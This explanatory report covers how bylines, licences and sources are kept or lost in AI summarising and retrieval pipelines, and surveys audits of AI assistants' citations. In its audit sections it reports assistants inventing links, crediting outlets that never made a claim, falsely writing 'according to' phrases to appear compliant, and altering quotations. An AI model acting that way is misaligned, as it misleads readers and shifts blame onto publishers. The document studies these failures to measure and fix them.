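# Attribution and provenance in AI pipelines: what summarising, translating and agent workflows keep and what they lose

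## What attribution and provenance are, and where a pipeline can lose them

Attribution is a statement, attached to content or a claim, of who made it or where it came from. Provenance is the record of a piece of content's origin and later changes. For example, a newspaper byline is attribution, and the newsroom's log showing that a reporter filed the story on Monday and an editor cut it on Tuesday is provenance. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI search, now summarise, translate and rewrite published material in bulk. They usually work inside a pipeline, a chain of programs in which each takes the previous one's output. The final output may not include the author's name, the licence or the links.

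The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a formal model of provenance and attribution. Its *PROV-Overview* (2013) defines provenance as "information about entities, activities, and people involved in producing" a thing, which others can use to judge how far to trust it. In *PROV DM*, the model itself, attributing an article to a person, organisation or piece of software means asserting that some unspecified activity produced the article and that they bear some responsibility for it. Provenance can also specify the activity. A pipeline can therefore keep attribution but lose provenance. If a program shortens an article and keeps the author's name on it without recording the change, the author appears responsible for sentences she never wrote.

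### What there is to keep

The five things that matter in practice are the author, the publisher, the licence, the source of each claim, and the history of changes. One common licence, Creative Commons' *Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 International* (CC BY-SA 4.0), covers most of them. It is a copyleft licence, meaning that anyone who shares an adapted version must do so under the same terms. Anyone sharing the material must keep the creator's identification, the copyright notice, the notices about the licence and its disclaimer of warranties, and a link to the original where reasonably practicable. They must also say whether they changed the material, keep any note of earlier changes, and name the licence and include its text or a link to it.

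Two qualifications in that text bear on pipelines. The duty to retain covers only what the licensor supplied. And people may meet the conditions in any reasonable manner, which can include a link to a page that holds the required information. One surviving web address can therefore do the work of the whole list, which makes the source link probably the best single field to protect if a system can protect only one. (None of this applies where a copyright exception already permits the use.)

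Unlike the rest, the source of each claim belongs to a sentence rather than a whole document. An article has one byline and perhaps thirty claims, each with a different source. W3C gives the example of Charles Joseph Minard's 1869 map of Napoleon's march on Moscow, which probably drew on the journal of a pharmacist who served with the army. Crediting Minard is correct, but a historian who wants to check a detail needs the pharmacist's journal.

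### The four carriers

Attribution and provenance information can appear in the visible content, as a byline, a name beside a quotation, or a footnote. It then survives anything that preserves the words, including copying and pasting.

This information can also be stored in the file or alongside it. Metadata is information stored with a file but outside its visible content, such as the author and date fields of a photograph or the hidden tags in a web page's code. A licence file in a software folder serves the same purpose. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* that the older photo formats, Exif and IPTC, carry no signature, so anyone can edit them. By contrast, Content Credentials are signed provenance records that follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and tampering breaks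 the signature. The individual statements in these records, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls assertions, cover matters such as how someone created the file and what edits followed. A valid signature shows who vouched for the record but, as Young and colleagues stress, not whether the content is true.

A watermark is part of the content. An encoder embeds it by slightly changing the pixels, sound or wording, and a detector can find it later even if the metadata is gone.

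Finally, the record can be stored separately from the content, in a registry or a database of fingerprints. A fingerprint is a compact code computed from the content, and a matching code in the database identifies a copy. Removing metadata from a copy doesn't affect the stored record, but somebody has to know to look for it, and heavy editing can change the code. Different items can also produce the same code, so Young and colleagues recommend that a person review possible matches. For images, audio and video, they favour attaching a signed record to the file and adding a watermark with an identifier that points to a stored copy of the record.

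Provenance is hard to attach to text. Young and colleagues found that signed metadata worked for text only inside structured formats such as PDF and Office documents. They also found that paraphrasing defeats text watermarks, which perform badly on short passages too. But according to the software package *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the C2PA standard has three ways to tie a signed record to text, one of which appends the record as invisible characters that persist through copying and pasting. This helps with verbatim copies but not with summaries, because a summary is written as new text and doesn't carry over the invisible characters.

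### An invented article

The following article is invented, as are the people and institutions in it. *The Saltmarsh Quarterly* publishes "Kelp returns to Sorrel Bay", by Mara Lindqvist. The byline sits under the headline, and a footer gives the licence as CC BY-SA 4.0 with a link. The article opens:

> Kelp cover in Sorrel Bay rose 38% between 2019 and 2025. Tomas Okafor, a marine ecologist at the University of Norrvik, has dived there since 2011.
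>
> "We expected to wait another decade for this," he said.

The words "rose 38%" link to a study by Adeyemi and Roth. A photograph by Ines Duarte appears beside the text. Her name is in the caption, and a Content Credential in the image file records the camera and one crop.

### Fetching the page

A program requests the page and receives its HTML, the code a browser uses to build the display. The HTML still contains nearly everything, including the byline, footer, link targets and hidden tags, but it holds only the photograph's address. A text pipeline never downloads the image file, so Duarte's Content Credential stays intact on the magazine's server and the pipeline never receives it.

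Many developers skip this step and start from someone else's copy of the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes such copies, offers files of extracted plain text, but stores page titles, hidden tags and links in a separate metadata format. Developers who download only the plain text therefore lose the titles, tags and links from the start. By contrast, *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a corpus for which each document's web address, position in the original archive and timestamp were extracted as separate data. The corpus text came to 62 terabytes, one fifteenth the size of the HTML, so it is useful to have a record of where to find the discarded material.

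### Extracting the text

This step loses the most attribution and provenance information, mostly by design. An extractor separates the main text from boilerplate such as menus, advertisements and cookie notices. As *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) explains, the older tool jusText cuts a page into blocks and classifies each by features such as its length, link density and the frequency of common function words. A byline is short, is often a link, and contains hardly any function words, so it resembles a menu item by those measures.

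Newer systems can also remove attribution and licence data. The extractor in *AICC* (2025), built to produce a large training corpus, deletes script, header and aside elements before its classifier runs. Publishers often put the byline in a header and machine-readable author and licence data in a script. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a pipeline that removes headers, footers and sidebars as whole lines, and licences tend to be in footers.

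Some systems remove attribution by design. *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (Akbiyik, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial extractor that processes over 30 million documents a month. It converts each segment of a page into a vector, a list of numbers representing meaning, and removes segments that are too close to known kinds of clutter or too far from the page's main theme. The list of clutter includes "Author", "Written by", "Source", "Publisher", "Copyright" and "License". The paper gives the removal of a photo credit, "SolStock via Getty Images", from a HuffPost article as an example of success. The researchers also tested a language model as an extractor, instructing it to leave out bylines, copyright notices, image credits and any line it was unsure about.

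The extraction tools are working as designed, since their cleaned text was meant for jobs like classification and search, where a photo credit is noise. Losing the credit becomes a problem when someone reuses the same tools to feed a system that will publish. *PACE* (2026) argues more generally that extraction is not neutral, because the choice of extractor determines what enters the pipeline.

An extractor's default settings are enough to strip source information from the kelp article. Trafilatura is a widely used open-source extractor, which HPLT's builders also used. According to its *Core functions*, the main function leaves out link targets, images and metadata by default but includes tables and reader comments, so it can keep a comment on the article while dropping the link to the cited study. The table shows the result for the Sorrel Bay page, inferred from those defaults and the usual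 treatment of headers and footers.

| Field | Where the page carries it | After default plain-text extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Author (Lindqvist) | Byline, hidden tags | Tags gone; byline usually gone |
| Publisher | Site header, hidden tags, web address | Gone |
| Licence (CC BY-SA 4.0) | Footer notice and link | Gone |
| Quoted scientist (Okafor) | Article text | Kept |
| Source of the 38% figure | Link on the words "rose 38%" | Figure kept, link gone |
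| Photographer (Duarte) | Caption, image file | Usually gone |
| Photograph's edit history | Content Credential in the image file | Never fetched |

Only the three sentences quoted earlier remain, perhaps with the headline. Okafor's name is still there because one of the sentences includes it. The statistic now looks like something the article asserts without a source. If Lindqvist had written "Adeyemi and Roth found that kelp cover rose 38%", any extractor that kept the sentence would have kept their names.

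Switching the options on recovers much of what is lost, but not all of it. Trafilatura's *Python usage* guide shows one setting that adds metadata fields to the output and another that keeps links, but only those within the extracted content, so a licence link in a discarded footer would still be lost. A filter accepts only documents with all "essential" metadata, which includes date, title and web address but not author or licence.

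### Splitting and retrieving

Many systems that answer questions use retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents when a question is asked and places them in the model's input. Whole documents are often too long, so the developer first cuts them into chunks and indexes those. An official tutorial from LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, uses chunks of 1,000 characters with an overlap of 200.

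A cut can fall anywhere. If one falls between the two paragraphs of the kelp article and the overlap does not span it, the second chunk opens with a quotation from "he", and Okafor's name is in a different record. Even after a clean cut, most chunks don't show where they came from. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes this problem for questions about scientific papers, where a paragraph may never mention its paper's title. The solution was to index every paragraph with that title. In the hardest test, the system had found the right paragraph only 30.6% of the time. Adding the title raised that substantially and also improved the answers. Keeping the source with the chunk can therefore improve accuracy, apart from any duty to the author.

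*ReqGenX* (2026), a system that reworks old software specifications, stores a document identifier, the source file and the section with each chunk. Later outputs inherit an identifier built from these, so a reviewer can trace a generated item back to its section.

A pipeline can store a chunk's source and still lose it in the next step. At retrieval, the system picks the few chunks closest to the question, so a question about kelp will not retrieve the chunk with the licence notice, even if the notice survived extraction. The system then pastes the chunks into the model's input, which two LangChain tutorials do differently. The one with 1,000-character chunks puts a "Source:" line with the stored metadata above each chunk. The other joins only the chunk texts, so the database still holds the source, but the model has no access to it and could cite it only by guessing. The two designs differ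 by about one line of code. *MTRACE* (2025), a question-answering system for multilingual archives, labels sources more thoroughly. It groups chunks from the same article, puts the title and document identifier in front, and marks where one source ends and the next begins.

### Generating and publishing

The earlier stages of the pipeline move existing text around, but the generation stage writes new text. It has no mechanism for copying a metadata field, an invisible signature or a watermark from the input to the output, and a source appears only if someone built the system to add one or told it to.

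To attribute an answer, developers mainly either instruct the model to cite as it writes or run a separate program afterwards to match the finished answer to its sources. *MegaMem* (2026) uses the second method. Its attribution module works on a fixed answer, so it can remove unused documents from the list of sources but cannot correct the text. The module reduced the average number of documents reported per answer from 5.00 to 2.31, with the same answer quality. *LMLineage* (2026) links each sentence to passages in the input with a confidence score. It does not rely on shared wording, because paraphrase and translation leave too little of it.

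The citation a reader sees is a new claim about where the answer came from, and it may be wrong even when every earlier step was done carefully. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports van Dort and Heuss's finding that, in one 8-billion-parameter model, a shallow process produced the citations in parallel with the answer. The finding covers only one small model, but it is reason enough not to treat a citation as a record of what the model used.

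Errors can also enter at the last step, publishing, even when it involves no AI. Most publishing software applies a template with the site's own name and copyright notice, so a summary of Lindqvist's article can easily go out under "All rights reserved" and a staff byline. Unless each program kept a log, nobody can later tell which of them shortened the text.

### Four outcomes for a field

A field that enters a pipeline can come out in four conditions.

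- **Kept:** the summary names Mara Lindqvist and links to her article.
- **Dropped:** it gives no author.
- **Altered:** it gives the licence as CC BY, without the share-alike condition, or links to a press release in place of the study.
- **Invented or assigned to the wrong party:** it cites a study that does not exist, or puts Okafor's remark in Lindqvist's mouth.

Young and colleagues similarly distinguish removing attribution from misattribution, though they have deliberate attacks in mind. Pipelines produce both without an attacker. Misattribution seems worse to me than missing attribution.

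 A reader who finds no author knows that something is missing and can go looking, whereas a false byline gives no reason to check.

The retention rate is the share of items in which a given field is present and correct after a step, so it does not separate missing fields from wrong ones. A system that omits the author from 30% of its summaries and a system that names the wrong author in 30% both have a retention rate of 70%. An evaluator can count omissions from the output alone, but needs the original article to check whether a name is correct.

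## Naming the source in AI summaries and answers

An AI system that summarises or answers from published work can credit its source by naming the author or outlet in the text, linking to the original, or both. A summary of the Sorrel Bay article might say that kelp cover rose 38% and end with a small numbered link to *The Saltmarsh Quarterly*. Readers who don't click the link won't learn who published the article, and most probably don't click. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they follow the links.

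How well a system can do either depends first on whether it searched the web. A search gives it a list of pages to credit, which it doesn't have when it answers from its training data.

### Answers without web search

Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested both cases at McGill University. For the first, they collected 2,267 Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026, 1,511 in English and 756 in French. They turned each headline into a question a person might ask, leaving out the names of outlets. With web search switched off, they put the questions to eight models, a cheap one and a flagship from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They used stories newer than a model's training data as a control.

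On stories old enough to be in the training data, 74% of the models' responses showed at least partial knowledge. Of those, 92% gave no source, not even a vague reference to "Canadian media". The share without a source was lower across all 9,227 responses about the older stories, at 82%, because responses from models that couldn't answer often directed the user to CBC or *The Globe and Mail*, which counted as a mention in the audit. Across the whole test, outlets appeared 6,845 times as recommendations and only 761 times as the source of a claim. Grok, xAI's model, produced 95% of those 761 attributions.

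The models probably couldn't do much better without searching, because training doesn't normally leave a usable record of which page a fact came from. Bridgman and Owen say they can't tell from the responses whether the knowledge came from Canadian newspapers, wire services or Wikipedia. When Grok writes "according to CBC" from memory, it names an outlet that probably covered the story but may not be the one it learned the story from.

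Asking a model without search to name its sources could make things worse, because the cheaper models also invented events. In June 2024, after the training data of OpenAI's cheap model ended, a burst water main caused a water crisis in Calgary. The model described flash flooding instead. Crediting that answer to a newspaper would have been false. A system that answers without searching should either say that it doesn't know its source or run a search.

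### Answers with web search

For the second case, Bridgman and Owen picked 140 articles from February 2026, 20 from each of seven Canadian outlets, and asked the four cheaper models about them with search turned on. The simplest questions mentioned only the topic. One, for example, asked what was happening with suburban malls and condo development around Toronto.

In response to these plain questions, the models linked to at least one Canadian news site 52% of the time and named a Canadian source in the text 28% of the time. The 52% counts links to any of 76 Canadian news domains, including a competitor's, so it is a generous measure of how often the models linked to the original. Depending on the model, only 1% to 16% of responses named the outlet that had published the article. Yet about two thirds of the responses conveyed some of the article's distinctive reporting, mostly in paraphrase.

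The researchers also tried questions that named the outlet and ended with "Please cite your sources."

| Company's cheaper model | Links to a Canadian news site: plain question | Links to a Canadian news site: outlet named, sources requested | Names the outlet: outlet named, sources requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 69% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 66% | 64% | 97% |
| Grok (xAI) | 45% | 91% | 74% |
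| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 29% | 59% | 86% |

Bridgman and Owen conclude that poor naming is a design choice, not a technical limit. That's probably right, but the last column is weak evidence for it, because the question supplied the name and the model only had to repeat it. The link columns are more informative. The two cues together doubled the links from Grok and ChatGPT but made no difference for Gemini or Claude, so adding cues is not a dependable fix.

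The results may not carry over to better models or to the consumer apps. The audit reports no significant differences in a pilot of 407 flagship responses, but its p-value for Canadian links is below 0.001, which would be significant. In a spot check of five articles in the consumer apps, Claude cited Canadian sources better than in any other configuration. The audit didn't cover Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results.

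### Pages read and pages credited

An answer with one link looks well attributed even if the system read ten pages to write it. In *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (*Data & Policy*, 2026), Strauss, Yang and colleagues measured the difference between the number of pages a system reads and the number it links to. They used 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, written by 11 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question, collected the answers.

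The researchers defined the attribution gap for each answer as the number of distinct pages in the model's search log minus the number of distinct pages it cited. They excluded numbered citations that didn't lead to a source and any cited web addresses that weren't in the log.

Google's Gemini models cited nothing in 92% of their answers, compared with 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o models. Perplexity's Sonar models nearly always cited something, but read a median of ten pages per question and left a median of five uncited.

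To compare the companies on the same kind of question, Strauss and colleagues fitted a statistical model in two parts, one for whether there is any gap and one for its size:

expected gap = (probability of a gap) × (average size of a gap when there is one)

For a current-affairs question with five search results, Sonar had a 99.3% chance of a gap and an expected gap of 3.12 pages. Gemini had a 70.3% chance and an expected gap of 3.04 pages. When a gap occurred, it therefore averaged about 3.1 pages for Sonar and 4.3 for Gemini (the expected gap divided by the chance of one). Gemini's lower chance of a gap is not evidence of better citation, because 34% of its answers involved no logged search and so had no pages to leave out.

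GPT-4o had by far the smallest expected gap, at 0.18 pages, but Strauss and colleagues don't trust the figure. OpenAI's logs seem to list few pages other than those the model cited, and 7% of the model's citations pointed to pages missing from the log. A company can therefore improve its score on this measure by logging less.

Another weakness of the measure is that it treats every logged page as relevant, although some search results turn out to be useless and deserve no credit. Comparing models on the same question is more useful to a builder. Each extra page read added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the model, and Perplexity's own models covered nearly that whole range. How a company configures retrieval therefore seems to matter more than which company it is.

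The 92% for Gemini is hard to reconcile with the McGill audit, in which Gemini linked to Canadian news more often than any other model. The models were a year apart, and the studies also counted citations differently. Strauss and colleagues counted citations in the text of the answer. Bridgman and Owen also counted sources returned in a separate data field, which is how Google's programming interface supplies them. A developer who displays only the text may therefore be omitting links that Google supplied.

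### News answers checked by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists rate AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists rated 2,709 responses in 14 languages.

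They found at least one significant problem in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, ahead of accuracy problems at 20%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of responses, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. The sourcing category covers naming and linking, but also claims that the cited page doesn't support.

Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of responses. In 54%, it used phrases like "according to RTVE" but linked to another organisation or gave no link. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of responses.

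The instructions may have caused some of this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suspects that Gemini complied only in its wording. Ordinary users may see false "according to" phrases at a rate below 54%. But a builder who puts "always credit the publisher" in a model's instructions makes much the same request and could get the same result.

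Perplexity's answer to the Belgian broadcaster VRT about the "Gulf of America" listed nine VRT pages but used only three. The six unused pages included an article on abolishing first-class train seats and a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. Such a list would score well on the attribution gap, because citing everything in the log improves the score.

In the BBC's share of the tests, the proportion of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. Responses without a direct link fell from 25 out of 362 to one out of 237, but Gemini's rate of sourcing problems stayed close to 47%. The comparison is rough because the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

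The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still quoting the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). In the same article, EBU manager Luis Jiménez complains that AI companies make bylines invisible to audiences. He may well be right, but these audits score outlets and links and give no separate figure for bylines, so nobody can tell from them how often a summary would name Mara Lindqvist and not just her magazine.

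*Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a January 2026 study of which outlets AI tools credit. The British Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) put 100 made-up UK news queries to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. On average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single outlet, according to *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026). IPPR's *Revealed* reports that the BBC didn't appear in the answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, yet Perplexity cited it widely even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawler.

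### Copies, dead links and false credits

Asking a tool to identify an article is a cleaner test, because there is one right answer. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center ran such a test for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) in March 2025. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, for a total of 1,600 queries. They asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They had picked excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

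Together, the tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times. People seldom use a chatbot this way, and companies have since replaced these models. The percentages therefore matter less now than the kinds of error, which the later studies also found.

News articles get republished on sites such as Yahoo News, and a search tool may find the copy first and credit it instead of the original. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated versions for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. Bridgman and Owen saw the consumer version of Claude credit *Toronto Life* with facts from the *Toronto Star*'s reporting on a cancelled condo project. The *Star* has a paywall and *Toronto Life* was free to read.

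Paywalls and crawler blocks can redirect credit in this way without keeping the content out of AI answers. In the McGill test, the models conveyed distinctive reporting from paywalled outlets almost as often as from free ones (64% against 70%). CJR reports that *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler and that ChatGPT cited the Yahoo News copy instead.

Reference sites also get much of the credit. Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's responses to its questions for the EBU study, and 58% were Wikipedia. In one Gemini answer, a claim about Elon Musk was based on a Wikipedia page, which credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in *Le Monde*. Gemini didn't link to the Wikipedia page either.

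**Dead and invented links.** Of Grok 3's 200 responses in the Tow Center test, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages. A language model can write a web address the way it writes a sentence, by producing likely text, so the address may not exist. In the EBU study, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found invented links to its own site and worried that readers would think it had quietly deleted articles on contentious subjects.

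Attributing statements to an outlet that never made them does the most damage, because the outlet takes the blame for someone else's error. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian site 1tv.ge about whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, reports that Apple suspended its AI summaries of news alerts after false ones appeared on phones under the BBC's name and the BBC complained.

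Licensing deals haven't reliably prevented these problems. *Time* had agreements with OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the most accurately identified publishers in the Tow Center test. But ChatGPT identified only one in ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner also had a deal with OpenAI, and it didn't provide a link.

### Quotations and speakers

A summary can credit the outlet correctly but omit the person the article cites for a claim. "Kelp is recovering a decade early, according to the marine ecologist Tomas Okafor" may become "Kelp is recovering a decade early", which presents one scientist's view as fact. None of these audits measured how often summaries keep "according to" phrases or speakers' names, and such measurements seem to be scarce.

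The nearest figure comes from the EBU study, where reviewers checked whether quotations matched the source and were attributed to the right speaker. Of the 1,053 responses containing a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least, to 20% for Gemini. The figure counts misquotations and misattributions together, and leaves out summaries that dropped both the speaker and the quotation marks.

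AI assistants have altered quotations and attributed remarks to the wrong person. The BBC quoted a union leader, Sharon Graham, as saying that members could not afford "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity changed her words to "drastic pay reductions" and "without any compensation" but kept the quotation marks. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, to Volodymyr Zelensky, although the page it cited correctly named her as the speaker.

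### Whether common facts need a credit

One might object that much of this credit isn't owed. Nobody owns the fact that Türkiye is outside the European Union, and a reference work that footnoted it to a newspaper would look silly. In the EBU study, Gemini generated this argument in a response to the Dutch broadcaster NOS, describing the fact as "widely known" and in no need of a link. The objection is stronger when competing outlets report the same news, such as an interest-rate cut, because there may be no single one to credit.

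For facts like these the objection is right about credit. It doesn't cover what the McGill audit measured, which was reporting specific to one article, such as named witnesses and particular findings. Somebody had to find those things out. (Whether a summary that replaces the article can also infringe copyright is a separate question, now before the courts.)

Readers also use sources to check claims, and even common facts go out of date. In late May 2025, a broadcaster received answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that named Francis as pope. He had died in April, and Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death. A link to a dated article on the papal election would have exposed the mistake.

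A workable rule is to name the source in the sentence when only one retrieved page has the fact, and to just link when several independent pages have it. Ten sites carrying the same wire story count as one source.

### What a builder can do

The simplest way to protect source details is to keep them away from the model, so that it can't drop or alter them. When the program fetches a page, it stores the author, outlet, title, date, URL and licence in fixed fields, and the display template prints them beside the generated text. The program has to fill these fields before it extracts the text, because extractors tend to discard bylines and footers.

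Apple's alerts showed that the label needs careful wording. Above a generated summary, "AI summary of an article by Mara Lindqvist in *The Saltmarsh Quarterly*" is safer than a plain "By Mara Lindqvist".

Fixed fields work well for a summary of one article. An answer drawn from several also needs to show which source goes with which sentence, and here the program should take links from the retrieval record instead of letting the model write them:

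1. The program gives each retrieved page a number and stores its address.
2. The model writes only the number after a sentence.
3. The program replaces the number with the stored address and rejects any number that isn't on the list.

The model can then no longer invent an address, but it can still choose the wrong number. Whether the page supports the sentence needs a separate check. Strauss and colleagues recommend carrying a stable identifier and a relevance score for each page through to the final output, so that an outsider can compare what the system read with what it credited.

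This method links to a syndicated copy if that is what the search returned. Before storing an address, the program can look for a credit line or the hidden "canonical" tag, which some republished pages use to point to the original. Either may be missing. When the original is paywalled, it seems fairest to name the outlet that did the reporting and link to both versions.

For quotations, the model can mark a passage and leave the program to copy the words from the stored page. A simpler method is to search the source for each string in quotation marks and, if there is no exact match, remove the marks or the whole sentence. Either method would have caught the altered Graham quotation, but not the Zelensky error, because the words were right. To prevent that kind of error, the program has to store the speaker's name with the quotation.

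Builders who use an AI company's search tool should also log the sources behind each answer, because the mix can change without notice. According to figures from the analytics company Promptwatch, cited in *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026), Reddit's share of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers averaged 3.83% from mid-July to early August 2026 and 0.52% a week later. OpenAI gave no public explanation.

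## Checking that a citation supports its claim

If an AI answer states that kelp cover in Sorrel Bay rose 38% and links to *The Saltmarsh Quarterly*, there are three things to check, in order: whether the page exists, whether it supports the sentence, and whether the model used it to write the sentence. A short program can check that the page exists. A person or another model has to read the page to judge whether it supports the sentence. Nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model used the page, so researchers have to change the model's input or look inside the model.

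### Does the source exist?

A dead link can mean that the model made up the address or that a real page has gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, April 2026) separated the two cases. The researchers took the links from ten models' answers to DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions. Two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and eight were ordinary models with web search. The researchers also collected 168,021 links from three models' answers to expert-written questions in 32 fields.

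A program requested each web address. If it got an error or no connection, it looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. A dead link with an archived copy counted as stale, and a dead link without one counted as invented.

Across the ten models, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of invented links and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research the highest. For four OpenAI search models, every dead link counted as invented, though the sample for each had only about 300 to 400 links.

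Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent links at a higher rate than ordinary search models, 10.7% against 4.8%. But Gemini supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links, so the 10.7% mostly reflects Gemini's rate. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. OpenAI may have restricted the agent to citing addresses it had visited, but outsiders can't confirm this.

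The share of dead links also varies by subject. In the test across 32 fields, it was 5.4% in business and 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it ranged from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare.

Rao and colleagues call their rates for invented links lower bounds, which seems too confident. If a real page went offline before anyone archived it, the test counts its address as invented, which raises the rate. All the models they tested now have successors, so the method will probably stay useful for longer than the rates.

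The same researchers released urlhealth, an 83-line Python tool for checking links. It requests an address and, if the server reports that the page doesn't exist, looks for an archived copy. It then labels the link as live, dead, probably invented or unknown. Three models answered 435 questions and could use the tool to check their links and replace the bad ones. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

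The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated requests. When the researchers opened 600 of these links from the main test in a real browser, 89% were live or blocked.

A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. It's therefore safer to have the program delete flagged links than to leave that to the model. The experiment measured only whether links worked, so a model that replaced a dead link with a live one may still have cited a page that doesn't support the claim.

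Taking addresses from the retrieval record, as described in the previous section, prevents invented links, but real links can still go stale. Rao and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that a quarter of web pages from 2013 to 2023 have disappeared. A builder who wants citations to stay checkable should store a dated copy of each cited page.

A link checker also can't catch an invented reference that has no link. Rao and colleagues cite a count by Sakai and colleagues in which the share of papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, even though those papers had human authors and reviewers.

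### Measuring support: recall and precision

The standard measures come from ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023). ALCE scores each sentence of an answer, then each citation.

Citation recall is the share of statements needing a citation that are fully supported by the sources they cite. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together support all of it, and 0 otherwise.

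Citation precision is the share of citations that help to support the statement they are attached to. In ALCE, a citation scores 1 if its statement is fully supported and the citation isn't irrelevant. It's irrelevant if it meets both of these conditions:

- the cited passage doesn't support the statement by itself;
- the statement's other citations still support it without that passage.

Under the second condition, a source still counts if it supports the claim only in combination with others. Suppose one survey gives the kelp cover in 2019 and another gives it in 2025. Neither survey alone shows a 38% rise, but together they do, so both citations count. A third link, to the magazine's home page, would score 0.

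For example, suppose an answer has ten sentences that need citations and twelve citations in all. The sources fully support six sentences. Those six have ten citations between them, of which nine help support the sentences and one is irrelevant. Of the other four sentences, two have no citation and two each have one citation that supports only part of the sentence.

citation recall = 6 ÷ 10 = 60%

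citation precision = 9 ÷ 12 = 75%

Many papers combine the two into a single score, F1. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 = 67%

An answer with 75% recall and 60% precision would have the same F1 but fewer unsupported sentences. Most readers would be better off with that answer, since an unnecessary link wastes a click while an unsupported sentence may be false. Gao and colleagues also put recall first. When only F1 is reported, it's worth asking for recall and precision too.

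### Current scores, and why benchmarks disagree

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four deep research agents write investment reports on large US companies. GPT-5 extracted the claims, around 19 to 27 per report, and other models compared each claim with the page it cited. The researchers also collected the agents' scores on DeepResearch Bench, which has its own citation measure.

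| Deep research agent | DeepResearch Bench: citation accuracy | Finance: source supports claim | Finance: source lacks claim | Finance: couldn't check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 83.6% | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

The agents rank differently on the two benchmarks. OpenAI's agent comes last on one and first on the other, while Grok drops from second place to last. Rao and colleagues, summarising other work, report citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on DeepResearch Bench. On DRACO, a benchmark from February 2026, they report that the best system reached only 65% for citation quality. These agents mostly date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

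Some of the disagreement comes from the questions. The finance reports are full of figures, and all four agents did worse on numeric claims than on descriptive ones (Grok scored 50.2% and 61.9%). But much of the disagreement comes from how each benchmark counts.

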